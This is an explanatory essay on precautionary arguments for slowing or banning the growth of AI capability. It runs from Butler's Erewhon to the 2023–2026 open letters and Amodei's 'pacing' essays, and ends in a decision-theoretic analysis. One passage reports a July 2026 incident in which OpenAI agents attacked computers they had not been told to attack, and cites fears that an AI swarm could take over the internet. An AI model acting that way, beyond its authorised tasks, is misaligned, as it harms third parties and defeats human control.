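# Precautionary arguments for restraining the growth of machine capability, and the objections from lost benefits and enforcement

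## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Most calls to slow, pause or ban the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a precautionary argument, the claim that a serious and plausible danger justifies preventive action before anyone has proved that the danger is real. The danger in this case comes from the growth of capability, meaning what a machine or an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it will do harm. The English writer Samuel Butler first stated the argument in full in a satirical novel of 1872, using the steam engine as his main example. Petitioners, AI researchers and the chief executive of a leading AI company now make versions of it.

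The argument fits into four sentences:

1. Machines have improved very fast, and far faster than the people who use them.
2. Nothing we know about machines guarantees that they will stop improving before they become dangerous.
3. People can still restrain that improvement today, and later they may be unable to.
4. So they should restrain it today, even if the machines that now exist are harmless.

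Supporters of this argument need to show only that machines might become dangerous, that the harm would be grave, and that waiting could use up the chance to act. The argument leaves the remedy open. Restriction here means slowing, pausing, capping or banning the growth of capability, and supporters disagree a good deal about which of these they want. Critics have two standard replies, both of which Butler had anticipated: early restriction gives up the benefits that better machines would have brought, and nobody can enforce it.

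### The professor's case against machines

The narrator of Butler's novel *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range and finds a country that once had railways and has given them up. An antiquary gives him a copy of the treatise that brought this about. The treatise is by a professor of "hypothetics", a subject taught at the country's Colleges of Unreason, and the narrator's translation of it fills chapters 23 to 25.

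In the first of these chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, the professor starts with the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no physical science would have wrongly sworn that nothing conscious could ever come out of it. The professor argues that, likewise, the fact that machines have little consciousness now is "no security" against their having a great deal later, since a mollusc also has little.

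He backs this up with a dilemma. Some plants close their petals on a fly but ignore a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. Either such mechanical behaviour already contains a little consciousness, in which case the better machines have the beginnings of it too, or it contains none, in which case human beings descend from wholly unconscious things and conscious machines might do the same. Either way, conscious machines are possible, but the same reasoning would allow for conscious teapots, and it gives no reason to think that machines are actually becoming conscious.

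The engine differs from the teapot in its record of progress, which the professor turns to next. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and points out how far machines have advanced in the last thousand, while animals and plants have progressed slowly by comparison. If the world lasts another twenty million years, he asks, what will machines not become? The argument depends mostly on this extrapolation premise, the claim that past machine progress gives reason to expect machines of dangerous capability. The professor recognises this, and in the next chapter he returns to the speed of machine development, calls it the most alarming feature of the case and apologises for bringing it up so often.

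He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, not the machines already in use. "I fear none of the existing machines", he writes, comparing their relation to future machines with that of the early saurians to man. He concludes that this change should be "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it", and to this end he would destroy the more advanced machines in use, though he grants that they are harmless in themselves. He doesn't explain why harmless machines must be destroyed, but presumably it is because the dangerous ones will descend from them.

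The professor writes mostly about consciousness, while people who make the argument today write mostly about capability, but little of his reasoning depends on the difference. He is describing capability when he says that engines already outdo people by calculating without dropping a figure and by not tiring. A machine could outdo human beings at everything that matters to their safety without being conscious.

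### The objections he saw coming

Much of the treatise consists of replies to objections. One objection is that machines exist only to serve, and that people scrap the ones that serve badly. In the second chapter, *The Machines—Continued*, the professor answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", by which he means that people come to depend on their machines. He argues that without any tools, clothing, machine-made food or knowledge of mechanics, the human race would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers. He admits that people therefore can't get rid of machinery altogether, and asks them instead to destroy every machine they can possibly spare.

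Others had told him that machines can't take over because they can't breed. He replies that red clover can't breed without the humble bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Each part of a steam engine comes from a machine that makes parts of that kind, and people help machines reproduce as the bee helps clover. They do so eagerly because they expect to gain from every improvement. This is the most far-fetched part of the treatise, but it also has the closest modern counterpart, because the fear that AI systems will help to build better AI systems is central to the statements of 2026.

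He concedes nearly everything about the harm restriction would do. Rebelling against the machines "will cause infinite suffering". In the last chapter, *The Machines—Concluded*, he adds that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not return people to the life they had before it. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so losing it would be like doubling the population overnight with no more food. He thinks this suffering is worth accepting because the alternative is that our own creations gradually supersede us, and he thinks it will be worse if we delay.

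The professor also admits that people who use machinery wherever it pays do best, while anyone who neglects machines, uses inferior ones, or doesn't try hard enough to invent new ones falls behind his rivals and may even die as a result. He offers this as a description of the trap, but it is also the enforcement objection, because it gives each person a private reason to break the restriction he wants everyone to keep. His only answer to this problem is that people should act quickly.

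The objection he handles worst comes from people who would accept machines surpassing us. They argue that even if machines came to stand to us as we stand to horses and dogs, we would probably live better than we do now, since we treat our animals kindly on the whole and the machines would need our labour. They add that the change would be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride and would not come for ten thousand years, or even a hundred thousand. They see no reason to turn down benefits merely because somebody else gains more from them.

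The professor replies, "With those who can argue in this way I have nothing in common." He shrinks from the thought that anything could surpass his race, just as he would shrink from learning that his remotest ancestors were not human, which would cost him all self-respect. Butler published this thirteen years after *On the Origin of Species*, and his readers could be expected to notice that the professor, two chapters earlier, had used the descent of man from unconscious things as one branch of his dilemma. So when the professor has to say why the outcome would be bad, he appeals to a pride that his own premises have undercut. He also never answers the point about remoteness. Later writers name graver harms than loss of rank, including human extinction.

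His demand is still exact. He wants mechanical progress stopped immediately and every improvement of the last three hundred years destroyed. He would prefer to go back another two hundred years but accepts three hundred as a compromise, and warns that anything less will not be enough.

### The reply, the mangle and the war

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer him. Machines, this second writer said, are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a train is "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". Man is a "machinate mammal", and every invention adds to his powers. If so, the professor has described a contest between two races where there is only one, and his remedy amounts to amputation. (The second writer had a worry of his own, that machines would soften competition until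 human bodies wasted away.)

The reply works well for spades but less well for the engines that troubled the professor, who had pointed to steam engines that oil themselves and regulate their own force with a governor. A limb does what its owner wants, and calling a sufficiently self-acting machine a limb assumes that it would too, which is the question in dispute. The reply also doesn't address the point about dependence, since a person can be at the mercy of an artificial organ.

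The Erewhonians thought that the professor had won the argument and began deciding which machines to destroy. They argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a device for pressing laundry, which was popular with washerwomen. They ruled it dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, just far enough back to include the mangle. This fell short of the minimum of three hundred years that the professor had said was necessary. The law also banned all further inventions and improvements. In an earlier chapter, Butler writes that anyone who broke this ban was considered in law to have typhus fever, one of the worst crimes in Erewhon, where illness is a crime.

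Civil wars followed between parties called the machinists and the anti-machinists. The fighting lasted many years and, the narrator hears, halved the population. The anti-machinists won and wiped out their opponents. On the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, they had used every known improvement in the art of war and invented several new weapons, so they imposed the restriction by doing what it prohibited.

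Butler's fictional civil war shows how early somebody saw what enforcement might involve, though it is not evidence about real civil wars. His account leaves out the hardest part, a foreign rival that goes on building engines while Erewhon breaks its own. After the war, the ban held for centuries, and by the time the narrator arrives, violations are so rare that the authorities can be lenient about his watch.

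### What Butler meant by it

Butler had tried out the idea nine years earlier and gone much further. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to *The Press* of Christchurch that he signed "Cellarius", he traces machines from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* and concludes that we are creating our own successors. He calls for "war to the death" against machines, and wants all of them destroyed and the human race returned at once to its primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that our servitude has already begun.

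The argument is more careful in the 1872 novel than in the 1863 letter. Cellarius used the impossibility of destroying all machines as a debating point, whereas the professor treats it as a constraint and so gives up on total destruction and haggles over a cutoff date. In a passage of the letter that reads almost cheerfully, Cellarius also predicts that machines will look after us as we look after horses and dogs. In the novel, that opinion belongs to people the professor despises.

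This does not make Butler an advocate of restriction. *Erewhon* is satire, the professor is a character in it, and the narrator who translates him speaks of his "reasoning, or unreasoning". Some early reviewers thought the chapters were meant to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and hinted that "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at a different book, which he did not name. He told Darwin privately that he meant Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 defence of Christianity. On that account, the treatise is an example of how far a clever writer can get on analogies alone, and the eggshell that counts as a machine and the steam engine with a stomach are there to alert readers to the faulty reasoning.

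Butler seems to have had more sympathy with the other side. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he recalled a second newspaper article, written soon after the letter, that treated machines from a different point of view. The article became the basis of a few pages of the novel, which are the reply about limbs, judging by their position. It also led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*. So he probably wrote both the case against machines and the case for them, and took the second more seriously. Readers therefore can't cite Butler as an authority for restraining machines, though his disbelief doesn't make the argument weaker.

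### From prediction to petition

The next well-known versions of the argument are mostly warnings. In a 1951 talk on intelligent machinery, Alan Turing said he expected machines to outstrip human thinking soon after the first real successes, and he mentioned *Erewhon* when he spoke of their taking control. He proposed no restriction. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too quickly for its operators to step in, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He was asking for foresight, which is compatible with building machines as fast as one likes. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did propose a restriction in *Wired* in 2000. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he thought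 the knowledge itself was too dangerous to pursue.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made the argument in an open letter that asked for a six-month halt. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, the signatories wanted an "immediate pause" in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,100 people signed early on, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The request was more modest than that of Butler's professor because it left every existing system alone and had an end date.

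Two years later, in October 2025, the same institute called for a ban with no end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system within the coming decade. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". The coalition was unusually wide, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton next to Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the total later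 passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

This modern version is the closest to the professor's. It is aimed at a machine that nobody has built, and the people who signed it do not object to existing ones. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute praises AI tools that could help with pressing problems and contrasts them with the race to superintelligence. A large number of signatures shows that the worry is widespread, but it is weak evidence that the worry is correct, since most people who sign such statements have no special knowledge of what AI systems can do.

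On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison's blog.

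In the words quoted by Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for coordination later and would not change the present speed of development. According to The Decoder's summary of the reasoning, the companies believe that they are close to automating AI research, capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. Butler's professor made a version of each of these points. The signatories add a reason for not acting on them at once,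 which is that the tools for slowing development don't exist yet.

### Why "pace" and not "pause"?

About six weeks later, one signatory asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gives two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars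 of damage. This forecast is his own judgment, and he doesn't derive it from anything.

The professor feared none of the existing machines, while Amodei points to the conduct of an existing one and extrapolates only its capability. His case is stronger because part of the danger has already been observed. He also takes a different view of timing. The 2023 call for a pause made little sense to him because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of models that could. On this view, an early pause wastes the time it gains. A slowdown has to wait until the models are developed enough to study, but come before they are too strong to control. An extra year or two at that point could greatly reduce the risk, though it is uncertain whether anyone could deliberately time a slowdown that well.

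Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have; Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei has interests at stake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing for a public offering and that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. A market leader has obvious reasons to like a slowdown that preserves everybody's position, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, his main competitor,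 said he agreed about the need to pace development.

Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting the training of models or technical progress. He drew this distinction more sharply in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He also asks for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So he accepts most of the argument for restriction, but raises both standard objections, lost benefits and unenforceability, against a stop or pause.

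He can do this because the objections apply differently to each remedy. A pause is temporary, a ban has no end date, and pacing lets capability keep growing, but more slowly. Destruction goes further than all three, though nobody in the modern debate proposes it for AI in general.

| Remedy | Who asked for it | What it does | Lost benefits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Butler's "Cellarius" (every machine); his professor (300 years' worth) | Removes machines already in use | People lose what they already have | Someone has to find and break existing machines, against their owners' resistance |
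| Ban | Signatories of the 2025 Statement (superintelligence) | Forbids a future capability until conditions hold | People keep present goods and forgo later ones, perhaps for ever | The watch has no end date |
| Pause | Signatories of the 2023 letter | Stops training above a stated level for six months | Later goods arrive late | The watch is short, but a rival who cheats can catch up |
| Pace | Amodei | Slows the growth of capability | Later goods arrive somewhat late | Inspectors have to judge a speed, which is harder to define than a stop |

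The categories in the table overlap. The ban proposed in 2025 has exit conditions that depend on agreement among scientists and the public, so it would amount to a long pause if they agreed within a few years and would be permanent if they never did. Pacing can also be hard to distinguish from a pause, because a low enough speed limit amounts to one, and Amodei's three steps don't specify a numerical limit.

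## What is the logical structure of a precautionary argument?

A precautionary argument has three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The philosopher Neil Manson claimed in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle, the general rule that such arguments apply, has this structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004) set out his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might do. The knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy specifies what they should do when both conditions hold, which can be anything from stopping the activity to paying for research on alternatives. Destroying, banning, pausing and pacing are all remedies.

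Per Sandin had analyzed the principle in a similar way three years earlier. According to Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Sandin also counted the strength of the recommendation as an element, because a remedy can be mandatory or permissible.

### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known versions come from environmental policy. The countries around the North Sea adopted one in 1987 to control pollutants, and governments agreed on another at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stricter version at the Wingspread Conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* prints the Rio and Wingspread texts, and the table below compares them with the demand made by Butler's professor.

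| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | There is a threat, but science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautionary measures, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents |
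| Butler's professor, 1872 | Machines supersede human beings | Machines have progressed very fast, and nothing guarantees that they will stop | Stop mechanical progress and destroy three hundred years of improvements |

The Rio Declaration requires little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a polluter who takes no precautions still complies, as long as he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his reason. The Wingspread Statement does call for action, and it omits Rio's requirement that measures be cost-effective. The Science and Environmental Health Network held the Wingspread conference. In *Questions For Precautionary Thinking*, written for the network, Myers (2002) describes the principle in its simplest use as "a kind of emergency measure" for slowing a new technology.

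The modern statements about AI differ in a similar way. The employees' letter of July 2026 asks for tools to pace development, which one can support on Rio's grounds, because uncertainty is not a good reason to be unprepared. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence needs a principle closer to Wingspread's, since it asks people to give up a technology before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

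Neither version specifies what kind of measure to take. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm while the activity goes on, and repairing the damage afterwards. A ban on superintelligence is a form of abstaining, and pacing is an attempt to make harm less likely. Repair is impossible after human extinction, which is one reason supporters of restriction want to act beforehand. Turner and Hartzell also point out that people need to understand causes and effects to choose an effective measure, but the principle is meant for cases where they lack that understanding.

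### The machine argument, premise by premise

The four-sentence version of the machine argument moves from facts about machines to what people should do without stating the values that connect them. Written out in full, it looks like this:

1. Machine capability has grown fast, and it may well keep growing until machines are dangerous. (Empirical; this is the extrapolation premise.)
2. There are credible reasons to think that people could lose control of machines that capable. (Empirical; this is meant to satisfy the knowledge condition.)
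3. Restricting capability now would prevent this or make it much less likely, and a later restriction might come too late. (Empirical; this concerns the remedy.)
4. Losing control would be far worse than going without the benefits that the restriction gives up. (Evaluative; this is meant to satisfy the damage condition.)
5. When an activity credibly threatens a harm far worse than the cost of preventing it, and the chance to prevent it may pass, people should prevent it without waiting for proof. (Decision rule.)
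6. So people should restrict machine capability now. (Conclusion.)

The objection from lost benefits is aimed at premise 4, and the objection from enforcement at premise 3. But a critic could accept every empirical premise and still reject the conclusion. Two people who agree that the chance of disaster is one in twenty may disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, and further study of machines will not settle that disagreement.

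Premise 5 sounds like common sense partly because "credibly" is vague. How to make it precise depends on how much people know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but can't assign precise probabilities. Under ignorance, they can't even list the possible outcomes. Butler's observer of the hot young earth was in ignorance, because he would not have thought of consciousness as a possible outcome.

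There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate how often one would escape control, so the machine case isn't one of risk in this sense. Most writers treat it as uncertainty. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives it as an example, asking whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in millions of lives. The case probably involves some ignorance too. Stewart allows that a list of outcomes can be provisional and vague, but he doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one. This seems right, because a person who can't describe the worst outcome can't take steps to avoid it.

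### One matrix, three rules

The matrix below reduces the choice to two options and two outcomes. The numbers are illustrative units of value, and nobody has measured them.

| | Machines prove controllable | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 20 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for continuing and no lower than 20 for restricting, so a person who follows maximin chooses to restrict. She only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without knowing their probabilities.

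Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If the machines prove controllable, a person who chose restriction gets 20 when she could have had 100, a regret of 80. If people lose control, a person who chose to continue gets −1,000 when she could have had 20, a regret of 1,020. Minimax regret therefore favours restriction as well. The rule requires numerical values for the outcomes, not just a ranking, because regret is a difference between two values.

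The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance of losing control, continuing is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p, and restricting is worth 20. Restricting is worth more only if p exceeds 80/1,100, about 7.3%. At 5%, continuing is worth 45, so someone who maximises expected value continues, while someone who follows either of the other rules restricts.

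The size of the benefit also matters under some rules but not others. Suppose controllable machines were worth 2,000 instead of 100. Maximin still favours restriction, as it would for any larger benefit. Minimax regret now favours continuing, because the regret from a needless restriction is 1,980, while the regret from continuing when the machines prove uncontrollable is 1,020. Expected value now favours restriction only if the chance that the machines are uncontrollable is above 66%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome.

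The bottom row of the matrix is correct only if restriction works. If a rival would build the dangerous machine anyway, the bottom right-hand cell should also be −1,000. Restricting is then never better than continuing, and it is worse by 80 if the machines turn out to be controllable. The two options would tie under maximin, and continuing would be the better choice under the other two rules. So if the enforcement objection is entirely correct, it defeats the argument under all three rules, however much weight one gives to catastrophe.

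Restriction is more likely to reduce the risk than to eliminate it, and maximin handles that case badly. Suppose restriction cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 1%. The worst outcome would still be −1,000 under both options, so maximin would give no reason to prefer the safer one. The expected value would be 9.8 for restricting and −10 for continuing.

### When should the worst case decide?

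Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi contested the rule's rationality, and most of its defenders now limit it to special circumstances.

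Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) contains the best-known attempt. Gardiner adapts four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and thinks maximin is reasonable when all of them hold:

1. People have no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
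4. Those outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks most disagreement about climate precautions is over whether the conditions hold, and the same is true of precautions about machine capability.

The machine argument probably meets the condition about likelihoods, because people's estimates of the chance of losing control are personal judgments. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face give researchers something to study, but if they ever estimated the chance reliably, maximin would, oddly, no longer apply, even if the chance turned out to be high. Supporters of restriction would then have to rely on expected value or something like it, which would support their case just as well if the chance were high.

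Critics mostly reject the condition that gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. In the matrix, this condition means that the 80 units between 20 and 100 hardly count. Someone dying of a disease that better AI might help cure would disagree, as would Amodei, who opposes a stop partly because of AI's benefits.

Defenders of the condition can respond in two ways. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. People accept small chances of death for modest gains whenever they drive, so defenders of this view must explain why losing control of machines is different in kind. Extinction may be different, because it would leave nobody to enjoy the gains. The other response is to raise the guaranteed minimum, as the Future of Life Institute does when it says that the world can keep its useful AI tools and forgo only superintelligence.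 The condition is also much easier to meet for a six-month pause than for a permanent ban, so whether maximin applies depends partly on which restraint is proposed.

Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, gives a moral reason for prioritizing the worst case. Writing about the climate, she compares needless spending on precautions with a catastrophe that makes survival very difficult, and argues that justice requires us to avoid the outcome in which the worst-off people do worst. The comparison is less one-sided for machine capability, because the burden of a needless restriction would fall partly on the sick and the poor, who are already among the worst off.

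Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, unlike the loss of rank that offended Butler's professor. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and it would not be if enforcing a restriction meant a war like the one that halved the population of Erewhon. Steel's restatement of Gardiner makes this explicit by requiring that the precaution be sure to avert catastrophe with minimal loss. Few people would claim that any restriction on AI meets that requirement. Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic requires them to be plausible, and it is hard to say how plausible they should have to be.

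### Fitting the remedy to the threat

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Many decision rules recommend a measure that is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, so we can't use such cases to decide which rule to follow when precaution requires a large one. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures precaution. It uses the example of navigation, where different precautionary practices suit different stages of dealing with a problem.

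Steel's own version has three elements. The most basic is a meta-principle, a rule about which rules to use. It excludes rules that would make uncertainty a reason for inaction against serious threats. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called such claims trivial because he thinks everybody already complies with them. But a regulator who refuses to act until someone can estimate p in the matrix is breaking Steel's rule, and regulators have often used missing proof as a reason to do nothing.

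The next element consists of Manson's three parts, which Steel treats as adjustable. One first picks a safety target and counts any failure to reach it as the harm. One then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that doesn't lead to contradictions. The last element is proportionality, which Steel divides into two tests:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
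- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

If the aim is to keep people in control of AI systems, the least demanding knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible. The rule is then that governments should ban the growth of machine capability if it could end in catastrophe. But enforcing the ban could lead to a catastrophic war, so the same rule also counts against the ban, a problem critics call paralysis. A stricter version might require some scientific evidence of the danger. A ban would then pass the test if there was such evidence for loss of control and none for a catastrophe caused by enforcement. Steel says that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preventive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, then the principle can't justify that war.

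Under the efficiency test, Steel's principle favours slower growth over a ban if slower growth would meet the safety target, because people would give up less. Anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence therefore has to argue that slower growth would still end in loss of control. That depends on how the machines would behave and how well inspectors could enforce the slower pace, and appeals to precaution don't help to answer either question.

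### Who has to prove what?

Butler's professor is right that nothing guarantees future machines will be safe, but the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of danger. He therefore has to shift the burden of proof, by assuming that people who build machines must show that their machines are safe and that others may stop them until they do.

The Wingspread Statement makes this shift explicit by putting the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It had to specify this separately because, as Turner and Hartzell show, the shift doesn't follow from the claim that someone should take precautions. That claim leaves open who should take them and who should pay.

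Shifting the burden of proof means that an activity's proponents have to show to some standard that it is safe before they can go ahead, whereas usually its opponents have to show to some standard that it is harmful before they can ban it. Critics sometimes complain that this shift would end all progress, since nobody can prove that anything is perfectly safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. The standard can be lower than perfect safety, and the practical question is how high to set it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets it very high by demanding broad scientific consensus.

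Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, would divide the burden of proof. Opponents of an activity would have to produce at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity to get it approved. She would place some of the burden on proponents partly because a company that may proceed until somebody proves harm has an incentive not to look for it. Requiring permission gives the company an incentive to investigate. This reasoning applies well to AI companies, which control access to their own systems and know the most about them.

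Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with flexible, all-purpose intelligence like a human's. He argues that general intelligence has a short and worrying evolutionary record. Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, but he does not argue that governments should prohibit development. His conclusion is reasonable, but the wording he cites isn't enough to support it. He presents a text close to Rio's as the strongest form of the principle, but Rio is usually cited as a weak form and doesn't mention the burden of proof.

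Hans Jonas, a German philosopher, went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984). He held that people uncertain about the distant future should give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell remark that he doesn't say how much greater. The amount can determine which option to choose in the matrix. If the evidence suggested a 4% chance of losing control, a follower of Jonas who doubled it to 8% would pass the 7.3% threshold and choose to restrict.

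The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who systematically discount reassuring evidence will end up with false beliefs, and may do more harm than good. Defenders answer that a scientist tries above all to avoid accepting a connection that isn't there, but a regulator who misses a real danger may do far more damage than one who acts on a false alarm. This is a good reason for regulators to act on weaker evidence, but not to believe that the danger is more likely than the evidence suggests. Someone who inflates the probability and then also applies a cautious decision rule is counting the same worry twice.

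### Is the principle redundant or irrational?

The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks maximin is unnecessary. He says that people who don't know the probabilities can treat all outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes measured by how much they matter. He argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies, and also works in other cases. The matrix is consistent with his claim, since at even odds continuing has an expected utility of −450 and restricting 20. In a matrix like this, where each option is better in one of two outcomes, even odds and minimax regret always favour the same choice.

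But assuming even odds is not the same as knowing the odds. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating every decision as though its odds were known, as they are in a casino. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose someone lists thirteen ways in which machines might prove controllable, each worth 100, and one way of losing control. If all fourteen are equally likely, the chance of losing control drops to 7.1%, and the calculation favors continuing, even though only the list has changed. Defenders of the principle add that ordinary methods of managing risk permit precaution without requiring it, so an explicit duty to take precautions isn't redundant.

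The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued since 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule, because precise versions of it contradict other things that a rational person accepts. Stewart restates and strengthens Peterson's two proofs. One concerns a version that treats two acts as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose both acts carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to turn out well if there is no catastrophe. This version does not require choosing that act, though any sensible person would. Stewart admits that a supporter of precaution might drop this part of the rule.

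The other proof is harder to answer. It concerns a version of the precautionary principle that always rejects an act if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in an equally bad catastrophe, and if neither chance is negligible. This rule conflicts with the view that a person may accept the greater danger in even one such case, perhaps because the rewards are very large. So a supporter of precaution has to either deny that any benefit could ever justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe or accept some trade-offs.

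The economist Alan Randall replied that Peterson's original proofs assume a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and known relative likelihoods, and that the principle is meant for cases where people lack these things. This reply is weaker against Stewart, whose versions of the proofs allow outcomes and likelihoods that nobody can compare.

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. Suppose the evidence on machines allows any chance of losing control between 2% and 20%. Continuing has the higher expected value at 2% and restricting does at 20%, so trade-offs alone leave both options open. A cautious rule such as maximin can then settle the choice in favour of restriction. If the whole range were below 7.3%, trade-offs alone would favour continuing, and the cautious rule would not be used. This approach avoids the contradiction, but it requires supporters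 of restriction to have some estimate of the danger.

### Two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight

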